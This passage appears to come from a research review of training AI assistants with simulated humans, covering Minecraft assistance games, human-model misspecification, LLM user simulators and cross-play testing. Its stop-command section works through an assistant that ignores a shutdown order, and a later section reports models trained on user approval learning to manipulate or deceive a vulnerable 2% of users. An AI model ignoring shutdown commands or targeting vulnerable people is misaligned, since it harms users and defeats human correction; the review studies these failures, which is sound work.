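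The main method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing itself. A neural network with a memory takes the history as input and produces a policy, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the person's next action, and a prediction of the goal. The goal prediction gives a probability for each type of block at each position in the grid. The algorithm chooses an action by using these outputs to simulate possible continuations of the game. In the simulations, it samples the person's actions from the action prediction and estimates rewards by averaging over the predicted goals.

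The network learns to predict goals from simulated games in which the training program knows the person's goal, without applying Bayes' rule explicitly. Since a human model produced the person's actions in those games, training pushes the network towards the belief that would be correct if real people acted like the model. An assistant trained with the faulty model of brick pickers would learn to be 95% sure.

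With the cloned player, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the clone's building actions from 200 to 158. When the assistant had no memory, its net contribution was about zero, which is consistent with it having to infer the plan from what the person has already done.

### Eight simulated builders

The researchers recorded 18 building sessions with five people. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player who couldn't see the plan helped. They used these recordings to build and compare eight human models. Two learned only from the reward, three were clones, and three used piKL, which plans ahead while staying close to a clone. The prediction error in the table is cross-entropy, so lower is better.

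| Human model | Prediction error, people alone | Prediction error, people with an assistant | House built in 5 minutes | House built in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Clone, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
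| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

The models that learned only from reward build far faster than people and predict people's actions very badly. The best clone assigns a probability of about 15% to the person's actual next action on a typical step, while the PPO model assigns it about one in 200,000. But the clones build too slowly, probably because small errors add up and leave them in situations that the recordings don't cover. Planning corrects most of this slowness but makes the predictions slightly worse.

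The researchers tuned the planning setting to balance predicting people accurately against building quickly. Staying closer to the clone lowered the planner's prediction error (1.91 alone), but it had built only 36% of the house after five minutes. Straying further raised the share built to 60% and the prediction error to 2.28.

The piKL models also plan as though the other player will do nothing. Real people may leave the roof to a helper who seems to have understood their plan, or place a block just to show what they want. The clones inside the piKL models may have learned some of this behavior from the assisted sessions, but the planning step doesn't account for it.

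Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all eight. Most assistants reduced the number of actions the simulated person needed without leaving more of the house unfinished. Assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst.

This test can reveal an assistant that relies on the quirks of one model, but six of the eight models are based on recordings of the same 18 sessions with five people. An assistant that relies on habits shared by those people, or on errors shared by all the clones, could still pass. Four of the five had played Minecraft before, so the recordings show little of how beginners build.

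### The study with 16 people

The assistant trained with the piKL model of all sessions then worked with 16 people. Each person built one house five times, first for practice, then alone and with three assistants in varying order. The other two assistants were an expert human player and a program trained to imitate one. This program first learned to predict a clone's actions without seeing the plan, then learned from the recorded sessions in which the expert helped. Participants weren't told anything about the assistants.

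People rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation program and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with it than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke others that were wrong in the same way.

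The study shows that an assistant trained entirely with simulated people can help real ones infer-and-build style, on houses it has never seen.

The study provides much less evidence about partner overfitting, because only one of the eight assistants was tested with real people. Nobody knows whether the ranking of human models would hold outside simulation, or whether the assistant trained with the plain clone would have done as well with people as the one tested. The gap between 3.1 and 1.7 separates two ways of training an assistant, only one of which used a simulated partner.

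The participants' houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior over goals was about right. People who bring their own plans would be a harder test of its ability to infer goals.

### People who teach and people who don't

Someone who knows an assistant is watching may choose actions that make the goal clear. Milli and Dragan call this pedagogic behaviour, and they call a person who simply pursues the goal literal. A literal assistant interprets actions as if the person were literal, while a pragmatic one interprets them as if the person were teaching.

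*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a block-building task that starts with two blocks in a column. The person adds a third block and the assistant adds a fourth. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. A literal person who wants the tall shape is equally likely to add the side block or the top block.

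Suppose the assistant's prior is 20% for the wide shape and the person puts a block at the side. A literal assistant raises its belief in the wide shape to only 33%:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The assistant therefore puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. Starting on top would also lead to the tall shape, so a person who wants the wide one cannot get it. A pragmatic assistant reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have made this clear by starting on top, so when the person starts at the side, it concludes that they want the wide shape.

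If 20% of people do want the wide shape, the pairs finish the right one this often:

| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 80% | 60% |
| Pedagogic person | 80% | 100% |

The pragmatic assistant fails with literal people because half of them start at the side when they want the tall shape. It does better overall only if more than half of people teach.

Milli and Dragan prove that the order in this table holds in any common-payoff game. Let $H_0$ and $H_1$ be the literal and pedagogic person, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ the assistants that respond best to each. If the pedagogic person does at least as well with $R_0$ as the literal one does, then

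$$J(R_1, H_1) \ge J(R_0, H_1) \ge J(R_0, H_0) \ge J(R_1, H_0)$$

The first and last steps hold because each assistant is the best response to the kind of person it assumes. Mistaking a literal person for a teacher is therefore never better than mistaking a teacher for a literal person. The theorem doesn't determine which assistant to build, because that depends on how many people teach.

They tested this on recordings of 60 people moving through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which deducted points. The assistant had to infer from a person's route which colours were safe. One group played only for points, while the other knew that a learner would watch their route and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's score. The pragmatic assistant did worse than the literal one with the first group, as expected. It also did slightly worse with the group that was trying to teach, although this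 difference wasn't significant.

One reason is that people teach in different ways and to different degrees. Only 70% of the would-be teachers fit the pedagogic model better than the literal model. In simulation, that much variation lowered the pragmatic assistant's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal assistant's. This explains only part of the result, because with 90% accuracy the pragmatic assistant would still have beaten the literal one. Giving the pragmatic assistant a mixed model that predicted the teachers much better didn't improve its inferences.

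Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that pragmatic assistants respond more to what people do, so people have more control over the outcome even if the assistant's model of them is inaccurate. In the block task, this is true of someone who knows how the assistant interprets a block at the side, but someone who doesn't is more likely to get the wrong shape. They describe the signal as an emergent convention, so it carries the same risk with new partners as the conventions of self-play agents. It should be easier to guess than a Hanabi code because it follows from the task, but their experiments used simulated people, so we don't yet know whether real people would guess it.

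### How far off the inferred goal can be

A human model can also be wrong about the kind of mistakes people make. *Human irrationality* (2021) includes a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead, and so walks to a small nearby reward and misses a larger one farther away. An assistant that assumes people are roughly optimal infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. Across the simulated environments, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

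*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal. For example, people with one particular goal might be a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a pressure within a tiny interval. If the interval is narrow enough, they still choose it only 0.1% of the time, so the model looks almost perfect. But a recorded action inside the interval is overwhelming evidence for that goal, and an assistant relying on the model would miss it.

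Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the person's habits would have to deviate at exactly the recorded actions. Their second result concerns better-behaved cases. If $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, $\pi^*$ the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ the model, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*))\big]$$

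The right side is the model's average error in the situations the person visits, multiplied by $2/c$. The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity and is large when behaviour changes sharply with the goal. When people with different goals act almost alike, as the brick pickers do, $c$ is small and the bound allows large errors.

In simulated grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, better human models led to better inferences. Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing the landing game, trained a behavioral clone on the recordings, and treated the clone as the true human. As they moved the assumed human model from near-optimal play towards the clone, the error in the inferred reward fell. The test was fairly easy, because the only unknown was the position of the landing pad and every model was a mixture of the clone and near-optimal play, which leaves out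 many other ways a model could be wrong.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure error by how differently two reward functions rank the possible policies. They object to using the distance between reward parameters because doubling every reward moves the parameters a long way without changing which behaviour is best, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but favour opposite behaviour.

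By this measure, standard models of human behaviour give no guarantee if they are even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future or how they think the world works. This is because a reward function can contain terms that cancel out over time at one discount rate, so they don't affect behaviour. At a slightly different rate they no longer cancel, and because they can be any size, the remainder can outweigh the rest of the reward. Being wrong about how noisy people's choices are doesn't cause this problem in this analysis.

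These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of them. The Minecraft game restricts them heavily, since every goal is a house and each block counts the same, so Hong and colleagues' more hopeful results are probably the better guide there. An assistant that has to infer open-ended preferences has much less protection from these worst cases.

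### When the person says stop

People can correct a mistaken assistant by telling it to stop, but only if it obeys. Earlier theorems showed that an assistant that is uncertain about the goal has a reason to obey, because the command is evidence that it is doing something wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that these theorems assume the assistant draws correct conclusions from the evidence. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for an assistance game.)

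In his example, a system can take a safe action that earns 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to earn 2 or −50. Only the person knows which amount the risky action will earn. In one case in ten, a programming error flips a sign, so the system expects 54 where the true value is −50. It then takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. The error coincides with a true value of −50 in 5% of cases, and no human strategy can raise the expected score above −1.05.

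Adding a stop button halfway doesn't help, because the faulty system still assigns a higher expected score to carrying on. If the programmers hard-code the system to obey the button, the person can order the safe action and press the button if the system disobeys, which gives an expected score of 0.9. This fails if the system can take a route on which the button doesn't work.

Carey's system has a faulty reward function, but a faulty human model can have the same effect. In the earlier example, the assistant is 95% sure of house A after two red bricks. As it starts to fetch the rest, the person says "stop". The assistant correctly assumes that people say this 60% of the time when it has the wrong house and 10% of the time when it has the right one. Its belief in A falls to 77%, so it expects to gain 3.1 points by carrying on and ignores the command. With the right model of brick picking,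 its belief would have fallen from 59% to 19%, and it would have expected to lose 14.2 points by carrying on. The error came entirely from how it interpreted the earlier picks.

*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an assistant in such a game does shut down when it should. They include that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the assistant knows what the person has observed, both of which are hard to guarantee with real people. Carey instead recommends a small, separately verified module that carries out shutdown commands even if the rest of the system is wrong about the person. The system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and his examples show that simple changes to the system's reward don't reliably achieve this.

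## Training language-model assistants with simulated users

Chat assistants also have to infer what someone wants, usually from a few typed messages. Researchers often train them with a user simulator, a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) describe their paper, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, as the first systematic test of how the choice of simulator affects the way the trained assistant works with people.

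### How the training works

Their procedure is typical of this kind of training:

1. A language model reads a real conversation and summarizes what the user wanted, such as rewriting a text concisely. This summary is the intent, $z$.
2. The simulator's prompt contains the intent, and the simulator writes the user's messages. The assistant sees only the conversation so far.
3. The two models take turns until the simulator ends the conversation or has written five messages. Five is enough for 91% of the real conversations in the data.
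4. Two other language models act as judges. They see the whole conversation and the intent, and each scores the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average is the reward.
5. The assistant goes through five conversations from the same starting point. The learning algorithm compares their rewards and makes the replies in the better ones more likely.

A training run used about 96,000 simulated conversations and took three days on eight graphics processors. In the later study, human participants typically needed 78 seconds to write a message and earned $15 an hour. At those rates, having people write five messages for every training conversation would take 10,400 hours and cost $156,000.

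Suh and colleagues treat the user as the environment's transition function, which determines what situation follows each action. If $o_t$ is the conversation up to the user's message number $t$, $a_t$ is the assistant's reply and $u_{t+1}$ is the user's next message, then

$$P(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t, z) = \pi_H(u_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t, z)$$

The right side is the user's policy. In a chat, unlike in Overcooked, the user's replies are the whole environment, so replacing the person with a program changes everything the assistant learns from except the judges. The user's intent plays the same role as the hidden goal $\theta$ in an assistance game.

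A language model that plays a user tends to give the same kind of response to a given assistant reply, whereas real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed.

Suppose someone asks for a cover letter without naming the job. The assistant can write a draft or ask about the job first. A draft earns a reward of 9 if the user then volunteers the missing details and 4 otherwise, while asking first always earns 8. If the simulator volunteers the details 90% of the time, drafting earns 8.5 on average and the assistant learns not to ask. If people volunteer them 30% of the time, drafting earns 5.5 on average, which is less than asking would earn.

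### Four simulators for one assistant

Suh and colleagues changed only the simulator, keeping the judges, the learning algorithm and the starting assistant the same. The starting assistant was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. All four simulators used a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family.

- **Plain role-player.** A prompt gives the model the intent and tells it to act as a human user, keep its requests vague and make occasional mistakes. Most earlier work used this kind of simulator.
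- **Role-player with real openings.** The first message comes from a real conversation, and the model writes the rest.
- **Role-player with personas.** This version also uses real openings, and its prompt includes a randomly chosen description, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typing errors.
- **Tuned simulator.** The model learns to predict what users wrote in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI models. It also starts from a real opening.

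The tuned simulator is a clone like the Overcooked ones, but it imitates users' messages instead of players' moves. Tuning raised the probability that the model typically gave to the next piece of a real user's message from about 13% to 24%. Like the Overcooked clones, it sometimes got stuck, repeating its previous message. The program then sampled a new message with slightly more randomness.

### What people preferred

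The researchers recruited 283 people online and asked each to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. At every turn, participants saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, and the conversation continued from the reply they chose. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. The win rates below count a tie as half a win.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
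|---|---|---|
| Trained with the plain role-player, against the starting assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the tuned simulator, against the starting assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the tuned simulator, against trained with the plain role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the plain role-player made no measurable difference to people, although it raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Participants often described the assistant trained with the tuned simulator as personal and attentive to context, but some found its answers too long when they wanted something brief. They liked the thoroughness of the assistant trained with the role-player but often called it stiff and full of bullet points.

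The study did not include the two improved role-players. The tuned simulator differs from the plain one in both its training and its real openings, so the 57.3% reflects both differences. The researchers trained only one 3-billion-parameter assistant with each simulator for these comparisons. The confidence intervals cover variation between participants, but another training run with the same simulator might have produced a somewhat better or worse assistant.

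The study's writing tasks probably favoured the tuned simulator, because an automated test found its largest advantages over the plain role-player in creative writing, role-playing and editing, and no significant difference in mathematics or coding. But both assistants continued from whichever reply the participant chose, which probably hid some of the difference between them. Participants could avoid a poor reply that would have derailed the conversation by choosing the other one.

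The assistants were also very small by current standards. A stronger model may already ask for missing details when it needs them, and would then gain less from training with a realistic simulator. It may also be better at finding replies that work only with the simulator.

### Testing each assistant with the other simulators

Suh and colleagues also paired every assistant with every simulator, a form of cross-play. They added a second tuned simulator that no assistant had trained with. Its tuning data came from WildChat conversations from a later period, with different OpenAI models.

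| Test partner | Starting assistant | Trained with plain role-player | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
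| Second tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because every assistant scores higher with the cooperative simulators. The assistant trained with the plain role-player and the one trained with the tuned simulator differ by 0.2 points when tested with the plain role-player, and by 9.8 points when tested with the second tuned simulator. Earlier studies usually tested an assistant with the same role-player used to train it, so they could not detect this difference.

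The table still overstates how useful the plain role-player is. The assistant trained with it scored about 12 points higher than the starting assistant with both tuned simulators, yet people had no preference between the two assistants. One likely reason is that the judges that supplied the training reward also produced these scores. An assistant can overfit to those judges as well as to its simulated partner, and testing it with a different partner reveals only overfitting to the partner.

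The gap also depends on the length of the conversation. Suh and colleagues compared an assistant trained with the tuned simulator to one trained with the role-player given real openings. When that role-player was the test partner, the gap stayed about the same at all conversation lengths. When the tuned simulator was the test partner, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, but the one trained with the role-player declined faster. This is the compounding of errors that the side-by-side bound describes.

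One assistant had trained with the tuned simulator, so the test with that simulator favoured it. In the human study, its win rate also tended to rise with each turn, but people made only about 90 to 100 choices per turn for each pair of assistants, too few to establish a trend.

### Larger simulators, and no simulator at all

For a broader test, the researchers used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations kept out of training. The assistant writes the next reply in each one, and three judge models not used in training check it against about 11 requirements.

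| Training | Wins against the starting assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Plain role-player | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-player with real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-player with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Tuned simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Real conversations, no simulator | 67.9% | 61.0% |

The last row describes a simpler method that trains the assistant without a simulated user. The assistant gets a real conversation up to some point and writes one reply, which the judges score. On this test, it beat all three assistants trained with role-players and was level with the one trained with the tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of their comparisons.

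WildBench favours the simpler method because it tests exactly what that method trains. Its scores can't reflect the benefit of asking a question that helps two turns later. In tests with the simulators, the assistant trained with the tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the one trained without a simulator. But Suh and colleagues did not compare these two assistants in conversations with people, so the evidence that training with a good simulator is better than training without one comes entirely from simulated conversations.

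A more capable role-playing model did not help much. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter model behind the persona version with newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters changed the share of requirements met from 57.7% to 57.5% and 59.2%, and neither assistant was significantly better than the original. Assistants trained with tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of requirements. Only the increase to 32 billion parameters brought a clear improvement, since the assistants trained with the two smaller simulators did not differ significantly.

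Suh and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the variety in real users' messages better when trained on those messages. A larger role-playing model writes more fluently, but that doesn't make it more like a typical user.

### How simulated users differ from people

Much of the evidence on simulated users comes from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. The simulated customer gets written instructions, such as which order to return. The agent can look up and change records, and an automatic check compares the final records with the correct result.

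Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent was the same throughout. GPT-4o's messages show typical differences:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| use polite language | 15.3% | 49.0% |
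| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, and they seldom blamed the agent for mistakes. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and a higher share with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

They also combined several measures of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside the GPT family, stronger general ability did not reliably make a model a more realistic customer.

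In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's measured success depends on which model plays the customer. A GPT-4o agent completed 67.0% of the shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the benchmark during training, which could explain some of this difference.

The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with a simulated customer ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. The agent therefore averaged 50% with simulated customers, compared with 45.2% with American participants. It succeeded more often with people than with the simulator on the hardest tasks (30.8% instead of 0%) and less often on moderately hard ones (39.0% instead of 60%).

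The result for the hardest tasks partly reflects how the researchers chose them. They put a task in that group if the agent failed it in all five attempts with the simulator. An agent that can complete a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so the agent would probably have scored above 0% if retested with the same simulator. The drop on moderately hard tasks is much larger than this selection effect alone would produce.

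In the United States, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. The simulator predicted success least accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian participants, so an assistant trained with it would get the least relevant practice for some of the people it already serves worst.

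The causes of failure also differed between simulated and human customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with each. The agent was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. The user was at fault in 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. Simulated users therefore give an agent practice at avoiding its own errors but too little at recovering from a customer's misunderstanding.

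### Making simulated users more realistic

The simplest remedy is a better prompt, but results so far are weak. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, using real openings raised the share of WildBench requirements met by 3.0 points. Adding personas raised it by only another 1.1 points, and a direct comparison found no statistically significant difference between the assistants trained with and without them. Personas helped somewhat more when the second tuned simulator was the test partner.

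Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on the differences they had found and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features of the messages became more humanlike, but the simulator's overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its predictions of the agent's success got worse.

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, explain one way such prompts fail. When the instructions described the customer as extremely distraught, Llama 3-70b wrote stage directions such as sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote that it was upset. The same description produced different simulated customers depending on the model. Removing these descriptions from the shop tasks raised the agent's average success rate from 61.4% to 68.4%.

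An alternative is to base the descriptions on real people. One study used WildChat to build 7,275 profiles, each with up to 15 commands about writing style and examples from that user's messages. One command is to repeat words for emphasis, as in "the most the most famous food". A judge model compared simulated conversations with the originals on five features, and adding profiles raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched 93% of the time with or without profiles. On the other four features, the average rose from about 7% to only 33%.

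Adding user profiles lowered the agent's success on τ-bench by 3.2 points for the airline and 3.5 for the shop, averaged over six simulators. Some of the new failures are realistic. For example, a terse customer asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four when the task called for two. Another failure happened because the simulator didn't follow the task. The customer was supposed to insist on a refund and never agree to cancel, but a profile based on a hesitant user made the simulator agree at once. Zhu and colleagues did not test these tasks with people, so the lower success rate alone doesn't show that the profiles made the simulation more accurate.

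*PersonaForge* (2026) starts with a real question and has a language model infer who might have asked it, which avoids giving an expert's question to a simulated beginner. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compresses a user's conversation into a learned representation and turns that into style commands. Its simulated users, like the generated partners in GAMMA, need not match anyone in the data. Both methods still rely on a model's guess about what sort of person wrote the text.

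### Tuned simulators outside their own domain

Tuning simulators on real users is the best-supported approach for training assistants, but the comparison by Zhou and colleagues seems to contradict it. The four specialized simulators in their main results scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, below most general-purpose models. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained on WildChat users in much the same way as the tuned simulator of Suh and colleagues. On τ-bench, it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

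The most likely explanation is the change of task. WildChat users bring their own open-ended requests, while τ-bench customers must follow detailed instructions about orders and policies. Suh and colleagues expect their simulator to struggle on τ-bench for the same reason. Also, one study measures similarity to people while the other measures usefulness for training, and a simulator can do well on one but not the other, as in the plate example.

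A clone also has to respond sensibly when the assistant changes during training. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this. They recorded people shopping for clothes with either a helpful chatbot or a deliberately unhelpful one, then checked how simulators reacted to a chatbot unlike the one in their data.

Meshi and Goldman (2026), two members of that team, describe the results in a Google Research post of the same name. The data contain over 4,000 conversations. A simulator tuned only on conversations with the helpful chatbot showed more frustration and rejected more suggestions with the unhelpful one, as people had. So did a simulator with examples of human conversations in its prompt. A simulator given only general instructions stayed polite and patient. A classifier could still recognize nearly all the simulated conversations, including those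 from the best tuned models.

This is encouraging evidence that a clone can extrapolate, but one bad chatbot is an easier test than reinforcement learning, which exploits a clone's errors. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulations from the middle of real conversations and running them for only a few turns, so errors have less time to build up. But an assistant that practises only two turns ahead may not learn to ask questions that help only later. They also suggest retraining the simulator on new conversations between people and the current assistant, as Carroll and colleagues proposed for Overcooked.

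Researchers can also stop simulators from revealing everything at once. *JumpStarter* (2024), a paper on planning tasks, gives each of 1,200 simulated users one list of facts to withhold and another to reveal if the assistant asks. In the cover-letter example, this would give the assistant a reason to ask questions. But if simulated users always answer, the assistant can learn to ask too many questions, because it never meets someone who ignores a question or replies "just guess". Researchers would still need data on how often people volunteer information and answer questions.

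Developers have published some work on these simulators, but the papers here contain little about commercial training. Zhu and colleagues at Salesforce used their simulator to test agents, not to train them. Meshi and Goldman suggest, as future work, training shopping assistants with realistic simulators and then measuring how the assistants do with people. They say nobody knows how realistic a simulator must be for this purpose. Neither paper describes how the company behind it trains the assistants it sells.

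### When the user's approval is the reward

In the procedure above, the simulator writes the messages and separate judges supply the reward. An assistant can instead learn directly from users' approval, such as a thumbs-up. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models this way with simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them to win approval. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

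A small calculation shows why this is hard to notice. Suppose an honest reply earns 7 points of approval from every user, while a manipulative one earns 10 from the vulnerable 2% and 3 from the rest. Manipulating everyone earns an average of 3.14, so an assistant that can't tell users apart stays honest. An assistant that manipulates only the vulnerable users averages 7.06, just 0.06 more than an honest one. But with those users, the manipulative reply earns 3 points more than the honest one, so an algorithm that compares several replies to the same user would learn the difference quickly.

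A more realistic simulator would not fix this. If 2% of real people are vulnerable, an accurate simulator will simulate vulnerable users at the same rate, and the assistant will learn to exploit real people. Its expectations of users would be correct, and the problem would be that training treats approval as a measure of help. An unrealistic simulator can add a separate problem, since the assistant may learn to flatter in ways that only the simulator rewards.

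Williams and Carroll also considered continued safety training and judge models that filter out bad replies during training, but warned that these remedies may only seem promising. A filter has to catch behaviour that appears in very few conversations, and a judge model without information about the user may not flag a reply tailored to that user's weakness.

Later research has repeatedly used users' own reactions as a reward because they are plentiful and easy to collect. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulators that write a first-person assessment of each reply. Training 1.5-billion-parameter assistants with these assessments as the reward took much less computation than training them with rewards from an outside judge, and the resulting assistants met more WildBench requirements.

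That is a real gain in average quality, but WildBench doesn't test for the failure that Williams and Carroll found. It scores one reply at a time and averages over many users, so treating 2% of them badly would barely lower an assistant's score. Zhou and colleagues' study gives another reason for caution, because GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more generously than people did, both on how human it seemed and on willingness to use it again. The automatic check on the records couldn't replace human ratings either, since people judged 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures to be successful.

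## Testing for overfitting before people rely on the agent

An agent's score with its training partner includes whatever it gains from that partner's quirks, so an agent that has severely overfit to the partner can still score high. Developers therefore have to test the agent with other partners, human or artificial. The cheapest tests need only a computer and a few other agents, while the most expensive need a hundred or more paid participants.

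### Cross-play tables

The numbers in this table are invented. Agents A, B and C come from three separate self-play runs in a kitchen where the players start on different sides. Each cell gives a pair's average score, at 20 points per soup.

| Left player | A on the right | B on the right | C on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 180 | 40 |
| B | 160 | 200 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 230 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average 210. The other six cells average 87, so the gap between self-play and cross-play is 123 points, or about six soups. No pair scores close to 87, because A and B average 170 together and C averages 45 with either of them. A and B have apparently learned compatible conventions, and C has learned a different one. A developer who chose the agent with the best self-play score would pick C, the worst partner of the three.

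Two players can do better together when a particular one is on the left, so it is worth testing every pair in both positions. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) does this with 12 held-out partners, because players who see only part of the kitchen may be better in one role than the other.

Real cross-play scores cluster in the same way, and a test with only a few agents can miss a whole cluster. In Yokai, Wolski and colleagues trained eight agents per variant of their code, and in one variant three of the eight were clearly weaker than the rest. If all eight play each other, 18 of the 28 pairs include a weak agent. Those 28 scores come from only eight training runs, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. Wolski and colleagues therefore use each agent in only one pair per variant when they estimate uncertainty.

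The size of the gap can also mislead, because it depends on how difficult the partners are. Simmons and colleagues trained ten agents of each of four kinds for their spacecraft-landing game, then paired them with partners that none of the agents had encountered before.

| Agent trained with | New partners of the same kind | Partners of the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Partners with human reaction limits | 203.4 | 266.6 |
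| A population of other agents | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| A fictitious co-play pool | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| One partner that learned alongside it | 242.7 | 222.7 |

The first agent appears to improve with unfamiliar partners, but its score with the kind of partner it trained with was bound to be low, because all four agents scored lowest with the reaction-limited partners. The researchers found no clear difference when they compared it with the second and third agents on partners that neither side had trained with. The falls of 35 and 48 points are more informative, since they suggest that those agents depend on how their training partners were made.

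Cross-play misses any habit that all the agents share. For example, the Hanabi self-play agent that did badly with people had done well in cross-play. Simmons and colleagues say that researchers rarely check whether cross-play rankings predict rankings with people. Their planned study would test this directly by having 100 participants each play alone and with all four kinds of agent.

### Held-out human proxies

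A human proxy can expose habits that self-play agents share but people don't. It takes more work to build because people have to play the games it learns from. Carroll and colleagues split the recorded games between the training model and the proxy, which catches an agent that has learned to exploit a chance pattern in the training model's recordings. The split is much less likely to catch an error that both models make.

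In the earlier example, the agent learned to leave plates at a spot that no recorded pair had used, because the training clone took them from there 73% of the time. People would do so only 40% of the time. The proxy learned from the same kind of players, with the same input features and network design, so it may well extrapolate in the same way. If it takes the plates 70% of the time, the agent earns 7 points per plate in the test and passes, because carrying a plate earns 6. With people, it then earns only 4. If the proxy's rate were drawn independently and uniformly between 0% and 80%, the test would expose the mistake three times in four.

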